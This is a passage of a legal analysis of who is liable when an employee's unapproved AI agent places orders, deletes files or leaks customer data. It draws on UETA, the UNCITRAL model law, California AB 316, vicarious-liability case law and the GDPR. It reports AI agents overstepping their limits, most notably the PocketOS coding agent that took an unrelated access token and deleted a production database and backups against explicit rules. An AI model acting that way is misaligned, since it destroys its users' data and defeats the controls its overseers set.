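UETA is more useful for proving what happened. Section 9 allows evidence of any security procedure that shows who sent a message, and the drafters thought such evidence might be needed to answer a claim that a hacker had intervened. A login record can link an order to the coordinator's account. It may not show whether she or her software placed the order, but that makes little difference under section 9 if the software was her tool.

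The Act's rule about mistakes would not help the company here. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the deal if the software gave no chance to correct it. Suppose instead that the coordinator asked for 48 boxes and her own AI agent ordered 480. The drafters would call that a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake, unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it. Under the general law, the company is most likely to escape the contract if the supplier had reason to know that something was wrong.

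The federal E-SIGN Act, passed in 2000, has a similar but shorter rule. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. The company and its supplier would be arguing about that attribution, and Congress left the question to other law.

### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. This one covers systems that can act without a person's review, including those whose output is not fully predictable. The text leaves out the word "autonomous" to avoid implying that software has a will of its own.

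Article 7 is more explicit than UETA about whose act an automated action is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the action, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". This applies even if the result was unexpected or the user did not know about every step the system took.

The word "uses" could apply to either the coordinator or the company. UNCITRAL explains in the guide that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled how it operated, who benefited, the nature and purpose of the contract, and the practices between the parties.

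These factors conflict for the $48,000 order. The coordinator deployed the AI agent and set its permissions. But the company would have received the stock, which it needed for its business and she had no personal use for. If the supplier had already filled six large orders from the same address, that past practice would also point to the company. A court could therefore plausibly treat the company as the user, even though its managers did not know about the agent.

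The safer reading is that the coordinator is the user and that agency law decides whether she bound the company. A supplier would prefer the previous reading because it seems to avoid the question of her authority, but the guide makes clear that article 7 does not displace agency law and that the user may well be acting on behalf of someone else. The guide also separates attribution from liability. Attribution identifies a person behind the output, so that nobody can blame the software, and other law determines the consequences.

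An earlier UNCITRAL text was more favorable to suppliers. Under the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, the recipient of a message can in some cases treat it as the company's own even after the company proves that an unauthorized person sent it. More than 90 countries have enacted that law, though each may have changed it or left parts out. A supplier outside the United States should check whether the local version contains this rule before arguing about who "used" the AI agent.

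Article 8 of the new law, which is optional, would prevent a counterparty from relying on an automated action if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. An order for goods the company had never bought, in ten times the usual quantity, might qualify, but an order that looked like the last six would not, even if it surprised the managers. The result is close to that of the apparent-authority test.

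The model law could also cover the warranty statement. It applies to the performance of contracts as well as their formation, and the guide gives the example of an automated message rejecting an insurance claim. A message accepting a warranty claim is much the same. Article 7 would attribute the message to whoever used the system, but leaves open whether that person had the power to accept the claim. Under article 10, a party also cannot excuse a breach of the law, including consumer law, solely because it used an automated system. Here too, the rule would apply to the company only if the company was the one that used the system.

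### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) is a more recent and much narrower response to AI. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", a prohibition the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted".

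AB 316 does not create a new right to sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis starts from existing negligence law, which holds people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff still has to prove a claim under that law or another. The defendant keeps every other defense and can still present evidence about whether it caused the harm and whether the harm was foreseeable. It can also point to the fault of other people or companies, as PolicyRisk's *California AB 316* notes. Amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence the bill does not affect, according to a California Senate floor analysis. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill.

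If Moffatt had sued in California under this law, Air Canada could not have argued that the chatbot acted on its own, but Moffatt would still have had to prove carelessness, reliance and loss. The outcome would presumably have been the same, since Rivers rejected that argument without such a statute.

When an employee installs the agent, much depends on the word "used". The coordinator used the AI agent and its vendor developed it, but the section does not settle whether her employer used it too. A plaintiff would argue that a company uses any software that does its work on its accounts, while the company would argue that it cannot use software it has forbidden or did not know about.

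The company may not need to win that argument, because its best defenses do not depend on the AI's autonomy. It can argue that the coordinator had no authority, that interpreting warranties was not part of her job, that the customer should not have relied on her email, or that he lost nothing. AB 316 allows all of these defenses. The company could also argue that it could not have foreseen that a purchasing coordinator would let software answer customers, although this is harder to believe now that other employers have publicly banned such tools.

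### The FTC chairman on "rogue" AI agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has so far relied on its existing powers. Speaking about AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" after some AI developers had described their systems as slipping out of human control. He argued that nobody would blame a tool that had only carried out an instruction. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports his claim that audit trails later showed such systems had done what they were told.

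Five days later, an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Ferguson's remarks are not law, and Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court holding supports them.

His factual claim also seems too broad. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and backups, despite explicit safety rules from PocketOS. Brinsa concludes that responsibility should follow the access people give an AI agent as well as the instructions. This argument is better than Ferguson's because it still applies when the agent doesn't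 follow its instructions.

The headline of Zweifel-Keegan's column in *A view from DC*, that the FTC "says your company's agents are your problem", goes further than the remarks the column quotes. Ferguson was answering companies that blamed their own systems, and he did not address an employer whose employee had installed an AI agent without telling anyone. If the coordinator gave the tool its instructions, his comparison would make her responsible for it, but it does not establish when her employer is responsible for her actions.

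Ferguson's record suggests the employer's knowledge would matter to him. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. He thought the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool illegally. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr. An employer is not a software provider, but under a similar approach, a company that ignored reports of unapproved AI agents would be treated more harshly than one that had no reason to suspect them.

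Ferguson also said that audit trails "tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the AI agent had and what limits applied. A company is unlikely to have such logs for an AI agent it doesn't know about.

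## A messenger on a forbidden bicycle: Rankin v. Western Union

The coordinator's AI agent also deleted an order file that her company shared with a supplier. Nobody made the supplier a promise or told it anything false, so apparent authority is of little use. The supplier has to argue that the coordinator was careless and that the company is vicariously liable because she was acting within the scope of her employment. The company will reply that it never approved the tool. US courts have heard versions of that defense since at least 1899, mostly in cases about vehicles. None of those cases involved software, so they apply to an employee-installed agent only by analogy.

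### The racing bicycle

The Nebraska Supreme Court's *Rankin v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1946) concerned a 16-year-old named Bradford, who delivered telegrams in Lincoln. He had an ordinary bicycle and a lighter racing bicycle with three gears and better brakes. Western Union allowed him to cycle but had told him not to use the racing bicycle for deliveries, and he testified that he had never done so before.

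Shortly before five o'clock on March 21, 1945, the office gave him two messages to deliver. He set off on the ordinary bicycle, rode around to another entrance of the building, took it downstairs and swapped it for the racing one. On the way back he turned a corner in high gear, at 20 to 25 miles an hour, and hit a woman who was crossing the street. She won damages from Western Union, which appealed, arguing that he had used the racing bicycle without its knowledge and against its orders.

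The court relied on section 239 of the first Restatement of Agency, under which an employer is not liable for an employee's negligence in using a tool "of a substantially different kind from that authorized". According to the official comment, using a different tool of the same sort is still within the scope of employment, and any additional risk from the unauthorized tool is an important factor. If the employer asks for a result without specifying the means, the employee may use any usual or suitable means. A company that has never told its staff which software to use would therefore have trouble relying on section 239, unless its ordinary course of business made the limits clear.

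The judges saw no substantial difference between the two bicycles, called them "of the same sort", and held Western Union liable. They did not discuss the added risk separately. The evidence on that risk was mixed, since the racing bicycle could stop more quickly but had a gear made for speed, which Bradford was using when he hit her.

### Cars, a wagon and a wheelbarrow

Western Union cited nine decisions in which the employer had won, and the court thought all nine fitted the rule. In four of them, employees allowed to cycle had driven cars instead, and Western Union was the employer in three of those. In the oldest, from 1899, a man who was supposed to carry mail on foot or with a push cart had used a wagon.

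The Louisiana Court of Appeal's *Dunn v. Campo* (1938) shows why judges treated cars differently. Cosimo Campo ran a small grocery in New Orleans. His delivery boy went on foot and used a wheelbarrow for large or numerous packages. One day the boy borrowed a visiting salesman's car, ran into a parked bakery truck, and fractured the spine of the man unloading it. The court said Campo would have been liable if the boy had run into a child while using the wheelbarrow for small packages, which it wasn't meant for. But a car was a "potentially dangerous instrumentality", Campo did not know the boy had ever used one, and the judges thought it unreasonable to make a small grocer pay for the accident.

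Danger does not explain all nine cases. In one, a trucking company had told its drivers to make deliveries only in its own trucks, because its insurance covered nothing else. A driver used his own sedan, and the company was not liable. Although a sedan is hardly more dangerous than a truck, the Nebraska judges thought it obvious that the two were substantially different, which suggests that courts can read "kind" to favor either side.

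Employers have also lost cases in which an employee used a forbidden car. In *Defoe v. Stratton*, a New Hampshire case from 1921, a driver named Jalbert had been told not to use the Cadillac, but he took it when passengers arrived and the other cars were out. The court held that he had departed from his instructions "in a matter of detail only", because the business had already left the choice of car to him.

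### Implied authority

In *Wright v. Globe Porcelain Co* (1962), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey refused to apply the rule about forbidden tools literally. Floyd Gibson, a laborer who loaded the company's truck, had no driver's license. A few weeks before the accident he had driven the truck inside a building and scraped off some of its paint, and his supervisor had ordered him never to drive a company vehicle.

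The usual way to load the truck was to fill one side, back it into the street, turn it around and fill the other side. On January 29, 1960, Gibson and a helper finished the first side while the supervisor and the driver were at lunch. Gibson backed the truck out himself and hit a passing car, causing $710 of damage.

The trial judge dismissed the claim against the company because it had forbidden Gibson to drive. The appeals court said a rule excusing the employer for that reason alone would be "artificial and mischievous". It said the judge should have considered whether the circumstances gave Gibson implied authority to turn the truck around, since he would otherwise have had to stand idle. The court sent the case back for a finding on that point, so the opinion does not show who paid.

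The court explained that the messenger could have implied authority to do what his supervisor had expressly forbidden because implied authority can be broader when the issue is an employer's liability for an accident than in the rest of agency law. In this broader sense, the purchasing coordinator could have implied authority to use a forbidden tool for her ordinary work, even though she has no implied authority to sign a $48,000 contract.

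The judges collected examples in which employers were and were not liable. A bakery foreman in Connecticut ran out of yeast and took a company car against the rules because it was the quickest way to get more. A jury held the bakery liable, and the verdict stood on appeal. A garbage company was not liable when a helper drove its truck after the foreman had told the crew to stay where they were until he came back. The helper had no work to do at that moment, so his job gave him no reason to drive.

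The closest example to an unapproved AI agent is a 1937 Maryland case involving the grocery chain A&P. A supervisor told a meat department manager to deliver some meat a mile away but did not say how. The manager had a grocery clerk take it in the manager's own car, and the clerk drove carelessly and hurt someone. A&P had warned the manager not to use his car on company business, but it knew that he sometimes did and had not taken adequate steps to stop him. He also had no other way to make the delivery. The court held A&P liable. A company that knows its staff use AI agents and responds only by recirculating its ban is in a similar position, particularly if it has given them more work than they can do without the agents.

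### The English and Canadian cases

English courts start from what the employee was employed to do. A leading authority is the Privy Council's *Canadian Pacific Railway Company v. Leonard Lockhart* (1942), decided when the Privy Council still heard final appeals from Canada. Stinson, a carpenter and handyman for the railway, had made a key for a lock at another station in Toronto and set off to try it. Instead of using one of the railway's available track vehicles, he took his own uninsured car and injured a minor on the way.

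The railway had twice told its staff in writing not to use uninsured cars for its business. In the second notice, it complained that a telegraph messenger had taken a car while his bicycle was under repair and hit "a prominent citizen". Stinson's foreman had read the notices to him and reprimanded him once for ignoring them. The Privy Council accepted that the railway had not knowingly tolerated this, but still held it liable.

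The railway was liable because an employer is responsible for how an employee does his work as well as for the work itself. An unauthorized act counts if it is closely enough connected with authorized work to be a "mode", even an improper one, of doing it. Some prohibitions limit the job, while others only regulate how the employee does it, and breaking the second kind does not excuse the employer. The railway's rule was of the second kind, because it required Stinson to be insured if he drove but did not forbid him to drive. Lord Thankerton added that an absolute ban on driving might have changed the result, because the railway could then have argued that it employed him to do carpentry and not to drive.

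That distinction is hard to apply consistently. In *London County Council v Cattermoles Garages Ltd* (1953), a garage was liable for an unlicensed garage hand's driving, even though it had expressly forbidden him to drive. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), an employer was not liable when its bus conductor moved a bus a short distance inside a garage against express instructions. The court held that the instructions defined the limits of a conductor's job.

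English courts have also disagreed about forbidden passengers. In *Twine v. Bean's Express Ltd* (1946), a van driver gave a man a lift against orders, and the man died in a collision with a bus. Lord Greene reasoned that the driver had been doing "two things at once". Driving the van was within the course of his employment, but carrying a passenger was not, so the employer was not liable for the passenger's death. In *Rose v. Plenty* (1975), a milkman let a boy help on his round, although the dairy had forbidden it, and the boy was hurt. Two of the three judges held the dairy liable because the boy, unlike the passenger in the van, was helping with the employee's job, which was to deliver milk and collect empties.

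The Washington Supreme Court's *Rahman v. State* (2011) went further than either English case. An intern at a state agency took his wife along on a work trip, which agency policy forbade, and crashed the state's car. The court held the state liable for her injuries, although she had no part in the work, because the intern was still driving to an inspection. The state objected that this left it no meaningful way to limit its liability. The court replied that if disobedience were a defense, every employer could escape liability just by ordering its staff to be careful. It also treated an employer's power to make such rules as a reason for liability, because that power shows control over the work. A company's ban on AI agents therefore gives the company a defense, but it also gives the supplier some evidence that the company controls the work.

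### What remains of section 239

The American Law Institute's third Restatement has a single rule on the subject, section 7.07, which does not mention tools. The test is whether the employee was doing assigned work or was otherwise subject to the employer's control, or had gone off on a frolic.

The Arizona Supreme Court adopted section 7.07 in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012), a case about an engineer who hit a motorcyclist while driving back from dinner on a work trip. His employer was not liable because it had no control over his evening and dinner did not serve its business. The opinion quotes a drafters' note that lists thirteen older sections the new rule consolidates. Section 239 is not one of them, but the list begins with "including" and so may not be complete.

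Section 239 therefore no longer seems to be a separate rule, but the facts it dealt with can still matter. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* reproduces a list of factors from section 229, one of the thirteen sections. They include whether the employer supplied the tool that did the harm, whether it had reason to expect the act, and how similar the act was to what it had authorized. A court applying section 7.07 can use the same facts to decide whether the employee was doing her assigned work. *Rankin* also remains a decision of Nebraska's highest court.

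### An employee with a grudge

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) shows a limit on an employer's liability. Andrew Skelton worked on Morrisons' internal audit team and resented a verbal warning from July 2013. That November, the company gave him payroll data for its entire workforce to send to its outside auditors. He sent it but kept a copy on a personal USB stick. Early in 2014 he put the data on a public file-sharing site, and he later sent it anonymously to three newspapers. He went to prison. More than 5,500 employees sued Morrisons, according to the Supreme Court's case page.

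The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held Morrisons vicariously liable. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity to leak the data, but that was not enough to make Morrisons liable. The leak had to be so closely connected with what Morrisons had authorized him to do that a court could fairly regard it as done in the ordinary course of his employment. It was also "highly material" whether he was acting on his employer's business or for purely personal reasons, and he was pursuing a vendetta against Morrisons.

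The decision gives the coordinator's company little help, because she installed the AI agent to get her work done. The decision would help if she had used the software to delete the file of a supplier she disliked, but even then not every court would excuse the company. Under decisions quoted with a California jury instruction, *CACI No. 3722. Scope of Employment*, an act can be within the scope of employment even if it does not benefit the employer.

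A court would look at what the coordinator was trying to do when she set the software to work. The company might also argue that deleting a supplier's file served nobody's purpose and so could not have been company business. But hitting a pedestrian did not serve Western Union's purposes either, and the important fact there was that Bradford was returning from a delivery when he did it.

### Is the AI agent a bicycle or a car?

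Suppose the coordinator's job includes keeping the shared order file up to date. She tells her AI agent to clear out the completed orders. It deletes the whole file, including 200 open orders, and the supplier spends $15,000 reconstructing them. The supplier might face an obstacle the pedestrian in Lincoln did not, because many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss and may not treat a deleted file as damaged property. The company could also ask why the supplier had no backup. If the claim survives these objections, the two sides will disagree about what kind of tool she used.

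The supplier will compare the AI agent to the racing bicycle. The coordinator was doing the job the company had given her, on its file and through its account, and she could have deleted the same file by hand with one wrong click. The software was only a faster way to do the job. The comparison is even stronger if the company already lets its staff use an approved AI agent, because she then chose the wrong one of a permitted kind, as Jalbert did with the Cadillac.

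The wording of the company's policy may help the supplier too. A rule that staff may use only AI tools approved by the IT department looks like the railway's order about insurance, since it allows employees to use such tools on a condition. A rule of "No AI agents on company systems" is closer to the absolute ban that Lord Thankerton thought might have saved the railway. Even an absolute ban would be weaker here than in the railway's case, because driving is a separate activity from carpentry, while the coordinator was updating the order file whichever software she used.

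The company will argue that using the agent was like taking a car instead of a bicycle. Bradford steered both of his bicycles, but an AI agent chooses its own steps once the user gives it a task. The Nebraska judges treated differences in how a tool works as relevant, and this one adds risk. A person deleting the wrong orders may notice after the third, but software can delete thousands before anyone can stop it. The deletions in Summer Yue's inbox and at PocketOS show that the risk is real.

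Section 239 of the second Restatement, which the New Jersey court quoted, also excused an employer if everyone understood that the employer had no right to control how the employee used the tool. The company could invoke this exception by pointing out that the AI agent ran on the coordinator's own subscription, with settings that nobody in the IT department could see or change. The supplier would answer that the company controlled the account and the file, and could have cut off the software's access to both.

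The company's comparison with a car is the better one, at least for an AI agent that can delete files without asking. Software that could only suggest changes to one spreadsheet, with an undo button, would be much more like the racing bicycle. In a state that still applies section 239 strictly, the car comparison might be enough for the company to win.

It would probably not be enough under section 7.07 or in England, where the court would start with her assigned work. Stinson took a car, and the railway still had to pay. Updating the order file was the coordinator's job, and using the AI agent was a way of doing it. The company would have a better chance if the file had nothing to do with her job. If she had told the agent to tidy another department's folder, for example, the company could compare her to the conductor who moved the bus.

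The managers' knowledge could matter more than either comparison. The New Jersey court relied on a treatise by Harper and James, who thought an employer should be liable for a forbidden tool at least when the employer might reasonably expect an employee to use that kind of tool. Few employers in 1938 expected a delivery boy on foot to use a borrowed car, but a company whose staff regularly ask for AI agents can't claim that an employee's use of one was unexpected.

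### The company's own negligence

The supplier can also argue that the company itself was careless. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish vicarious liability from two kinds of primary liability. A principal is liable for *negligent selection* if it chooses an agent without reasonable care and someone is harmed as a result. It is liable for *negligent supervision* if it does not take reasonable care to train, monitor or control its agent.

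They apply both to a principal that delegates work to an AI agent. But the coordinator's employer did not choose this agent, so negligent selection fits her better than it fits the company. Negligent supervision is the more promising claim, and it would concern how the company supervised the coordinator and controlled access to its systems. The supplier might show that the company let any employee connect outside software to shared files, or that a security alert about her account had gone unread for six weeks. The supplier would also have to show that reasonable precautions would have prevented the deletion.

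A claim of this kind could succeed even if the coordinator was acting outside the scope of her employment. But it is harder to prove in one respect, because the supplier needs evidence of what the company knew and what a careful company would have done. In the Morrisons case, the trial judge had found that the company bore no primary responsibility for the leak, so when the Supreme Court rejected vicarious liability, the employees had no other basis for their claim.

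A ban on AI agents therefore helps more against some claims than others. The railway had posted notices, read them aloud and reprimanded Stinson, which would have been good evidence that it supervised its staff properly. These steps did not protect it from vicarious liability, which requires no fault by the employer. A company that enforces its ban has a good defence to a claim of negligent supervision, but only a modest defence to vicarious liability for the coordinator's carelessness. A company that ignores breaches of its ban, as A&P did, may lose on both. Its duties under data-protection law are separate from both claims.

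### Software cannot be negligent

Vicarious liability requires a tort by an employee, and software is neither an employee nor a legal person that can be negligent. The supplier therefore has to show that the coordinator did something careless.

In the vehicle cases, the employee's negligence was easy to identify. Bradford disobeyed by choosing the bicycle, but he was negligent in how he rode it, and Gibson failed to look before backing into the street. The coordinator was not controlling the software when the file disappeared. Her only careless acts may have come earlier, when she gave the software permission to delete files, skipped the confirmation setting, or let it run without checking on it. Breaking the company's rule does not prove that she was careless toward the supplier, especially if the company made the rule to protect its own secrets.

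In many cases the supplier will be able to show that the employee was negligent. The risk that an AI agent will delete things is now well known, and an employee who gives one full access to another business's records without keeping a copy has probably not taken reasonable care.

The case is harder if the coordinator was careful. She might have limited the software to one folder, told it to ask before deleting anything, and tested it for a month on copies. If it then deleted the file anyway, she may not have been negligent, and without a tort by her, the company would not be vicariously liable for her conduct. If she had instead given the job to a human assistant on the company's staff who carelessly deleted the file, the assistant's negligence would have been enough to make the company liable. The supplier could therefore lose its claim because software did the work instead of a person.

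Treating the AI agent as an assistant would not clearly solve the problem. In *Emison v. Wylam Ice Cream Co* (1927), the Supreme Court of Alabama said American decisions seemed unanimous that an employer is not vicariously liable for a helper's negligence if the employee had no authority to take on the helper and the employer did not later approve the arrangement. An AI agent that the coordinator installed without approval would be such a helper. However, the court reversed a verdict that the trial judge had directed for the defendants, so an unauthorized helper does not always end the case.

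California's AB 316 does not solve the problem either, since the supplier must still prove that someone was negligent. Some scholars would judge the AI agent's conduct by its own standard of care, which no court in these cases had reason to consider. Until courts or legislatures accept such a standard, a supplier who cannot prove that the coordinator or her managers were negligent may have to sue the developer on the theory that the software was a defective product. Gabison and Xian note that such claims usually come under strict liability, so the developer's care would not be a defense, but that software has features of both a product and a service. If a court treated it as a service, the supplier would again have to prove negligence, this time by a developer that had no say in how the coordinator set up the software.

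## An employee ignores data-protection instructions: GP v. juris

The coordinator's AI agent also sent 3,000 customer records to an outside service. If her company is in the European Union, the customers can claim compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, and a regulator can fine the company. Most duties under the GDPR fall on the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The company is normally the controller of its customer records. Its obvious defense is that it had told the coordinator not to use such tools.

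The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered a defense of this kind in *GP v juris GmbH* (April 2024). The case is direct authority on employees who ignore data-protection instructions, but it did not involve AI, so it applies to employee-installed agents by analogy. The analogy is close because the GDPR has no separate rule for software that employees choose themselves.

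### The lawyer and the leaflets

GP was a self-employed lawyer and a client of juris, a German company that runs a legal database. In November 2018 he learned that juris was using his data for direct marketing. He objected in writing to every use except some newsletters he still wanted. In January 2019 he received two advertising leaflets addressed to him by name. He complained by email in April and asked for compensation. When another leaflet came on May 3, he had a bailiff deliver his objection. Each leaflet contained a personal code that opened an order form on juris's website that already contained information about him, and he paid a notary to record this.

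He sued in Saarbrücken for the bailiff's and notary's fees and for the loss of control over his data. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections. It said it had been late in acting on his objections either because an employee had not followed instructions or because taking them into account was excessively burdensome.

The Saarbrücken court asked the CJEU whether an employee's mistake was enough to free the company from liability. The CJEU only interprets EU law in such cases and leaves the outcome to the national court, so its judgment does not show whether GP received any money.

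### Why the company could not just blame the employee

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller must compensate people for damage caused by unlawful processing. Article 82(3) exempts a controller that proves it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

A company can't escape liability by proving that it gave an instruction and that an employee disobeyed it. Article 29 allows employees to process personal data only on the controller's instructions, so an employee who ignores them is arguably acting on his own. But Article 32(4) requires the controller to take steps to ensure that people under its authority follow its instructions, and the CJEU concluded that the controller is responsible for seeing that its employees apply them correctly. The judges thought that letting companies escape liability so easily would undermine the right to compensation.

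When an employee causes a data breach, the controller can still avoid liability, but it must prove that no breach of its own duties under Articles 5, 24 and 32 caused the damage. Article 5 sets out the basic data-protection principles, Article 24 requires measures to ensure and demonstrate compliance, and Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. A company could try to prove that it met all these duties, or that its failure to do so made no difference. For example, a failure to encrypt its laptops would not have caused the damage if the employee had read the data to someone over the phone.

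The company had proposed a fairly similar test. It wanted an exemption where an employee disobeyed instructions and the breach did not result from the company's failure to meet its own duties, in particular under Articles 24, 25 and 32. The CJEU required the company to prove this and included Article 5 among the duties.

Article 5 requires, among other things, that processing be lawful, so a customer could argue that the employee's unlawful act is itself the company's breach of Article 5. The company would then never be able to use the exemption, however careful it had been. The judges probably did not intend this, since they described how a controller could qualify, but they did not explain how to separate the company's own breach from the employee's mistake.

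### Presumed fault and proof of damage

The CJEU called Article 82 a "fault-based regime" in which the controller has the burden of proof, although lawyers sometimes describe it as strict liability and the Saarbrücken court had thought it might impose liability without fault. The controller's fault is presumed, but proving that it did everything the law required can free it from liability. Under strict liability, it would have to pay despite that proof.

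A customer claiming under Article 82 doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, unlike the supplier whose order file disappeared. The company's precautions are central to its defense. If nobody can reconstruct what the AI agent did, the supplier may therefore lose his negligence claim, while the company may be unable to prove its defense against the customers.

Customers still have to prove an infringement of the GDPR, damage, and a causal link between them. An infringement is not damage in itself, even if it violates a right the GDPR gives customers. The damage need not be serious, and losing control of personal data for a short time can be enough, but customers must show that they actually suffered damage from it.

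Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, held in May 2025 that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse by an unauthorized third party cannot justify compensation under Article 82, a limit that matters for leaked records. The case, *Klagezulässigkeit bei verweigerter Anschrift; Entschädigungsanspruch bei unverschlüsselter Faxübermittlung personenbezogener Daten* (2025), concerned personal data sent by unencrypted fax.

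Compensation covers only the loss, so a court may not increase it to punish the company. GP could not get more money merely because juris had ignored him several times.

### Fines when management did not know

Regulators' fines follow a different rule, which the CJEU set out in two judgments on December 5, 2023. The better known is *Case C-807/21* (2023), usually called *Deutsche Wohnen* after the German property company. The company's group had about 163,000 homes and kept tenants' identity documents and tax, social security and health insurance data in an electronic archive. When Berlin's data-protection authority inspected the archive in 2017, it could not establish whether the group still needed the data or had safeguards to ensure it was deleted. In 2019 the authority fined the company about €14.4 million for an intentional infringement and added 15 smaller fines.

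A Berlin court threw out the decision. It read German law as allowing a regulator to fine a company only if one of the company's managers or representatives had committed the offense. The CJEU rejected that requirement and held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone acting "in the course of the business" and on the company's behalf, and that the regulator need not identify the person.

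However, the CJEU held that a regulator can impose a fine only for an intentional or negligent infringement. An infringement meets this condition if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking. Its management need not have acted or even known about the conduct.

The judgment does not fully settle whose negligence counts when an employee breaks the rules without management's knowledge. It suggests that the employee's own negligence can be enough if she was acting for the company, since otherwise the rule that management need not know of the infringement would have little effect. A company could reply that the infringement must be the controller's, so the regulator should have to find some failure in how the company organized its work.

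The second judgment, *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras*, concerned an app for following up people exposed to COVID-19. Lithuania's public health center chose a company to develop it in 2020. The center never signed a contract, acquired the app or authorized its release, but it helped write the questions in the app. Over about seven weeks, 3,802 people used it, entering details such as their names, ID numbers and addresses. The regulator fined the center €12,000 and the developer €3,000.

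The CJEU (2023) held that the center could be a controller, even without a contract or authorization, because it had influenced why and how the app collected data and had done so for its own purposes. The center would escape responsibility for the public release only if it had expressly objected beforehand. Its request on May 15 that the developer remove its name came almost six weeks after the app had appeared, too late to count as such an objection.

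The judgment also limits when a regulator can fine a controller for the acts of its processor, an outside business that handles data for it. The regulator cannot do so if the processor acted for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way to which the controller could not reasonably be considered to have consented.

Law professor Elspeth Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads this judgment as the CJEU's first on responsibility for AI tools that use personal data, although it never mentions AI. That reading goes rather far, because the judges described an app that asked people questions and stored their answers. The comparison with an employee-installed agent has a second weakness, since the app's developer was an outside company and the coordinator is an employee.

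### When the employee becomes the controller

An employer is not always the controller of what its staff do with personal data. The main guidance comes from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) start from a presumption that an organization controls any processing its employees do within its activities. In one example, a marketing department decides by itself which customers to target and what data to use. The company is still the controller because the campaign is part of its business and serves its purposes.

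The presumption no longer holds if an employee uses the data for her own purposes, such as setting up a company. She then becomes a controller and takes on a controller's liabilities. Her employer can still be partly responsible if poor security made the misuse possible. Skelton, who published Morrisons' payroll data because of a grudge, would be a clear example of an employee with his own purposes.

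A German court applied this guidance to a police officer's case in February 2025. According to Reed Smith's *1 500 EUR GDPR fine against employee for unlawful database query*, he had no official reason when he used his work computer in March 2021 to look up a colleague who was in custody. Heuking's *Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart* (2025) reports that the court treated him as the controller because he had acted for his own purposes, and considered a €1,500 fine appropriate. The court also held that looking up the data counted as processing, whether or not he copied the data or passed them on.

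Not everyone accepts that such an employee becomes a controller. The German law firm Brandi presents this as the view of the Stuttgart court and most regulators. But Brandi's *Informationen zum Datenschutz* (2025) states firmly that if the employee's act relates to her job, the company is liable to the people affected and cannot rely on the exception.

### Is using an unapproved AI agent a private purpose?

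The coordinator used her AI agent to do her employer's work and had no interest of her own in the 3,000 customers, so under the Board's guidance the company would remain the controller. Breaking a company rule does not by itself give her a private purpose. The employee at juris also disobeyed instructions, and the CJEU still treated him as a person acting under the company's authority.

The company would have a weak argument if it claimed that the coordinator chose the tool for her own convenience, perhaps to leave work an hour earlier, because almost any shortcut at work makes the employee's day easier. Her AI agent was handling the company's orders, whereas the police officer's search served no police purpose.

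A better argument for the company is that she decided how to process the data. The Board distinguishes practical choices, such as which software to use, from "essential means", such as which data to process, how long to keep them and who may have access. It does so to separate controllers from processors, but the reasoning is useful here too. Choosing an AI agent looks like a practical choice, but if the agent sends customer records to a new recipient, the choice also affects who has access, which is one of the essential means. Even so, a controller decides both the purpose and the means, and the purpose was still the company's.

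The controller could change from one task to the next, because the Board says that regulators should assess each processing activity separately. Suppose the coordinator also runs a small import business and tells the same AI agent to offer her products to her employer's customers. She would be the controller for those messages, while the company would remain the controller when the agent handled its orders.

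The hardest case is a transfer that nobody asked for. If the employee told the AI agent to update delivery addresses and it uploaded the whole customer list to an outside service, the upload served neither her purposes nor the company's. The exception still fits poorly, because it requires an employee to pursue an aim of her own, and she had none. A court would probably treat the upload as a mistake made during company work.

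### The US health-privacy rule

US health-privacy law reaches a similar result through agency law. Under 45 CFR 160.402(c), a hospital, health insurer or other covered organization is liable for a civil penalty if its agent breaks the rules while acting within the scope of the agency. The regulation expressly counts workforce members as agents and uses the federal common law of agency as the test. The AI software is still not an agent in this sense, so the penalty would depend on what the employee did.

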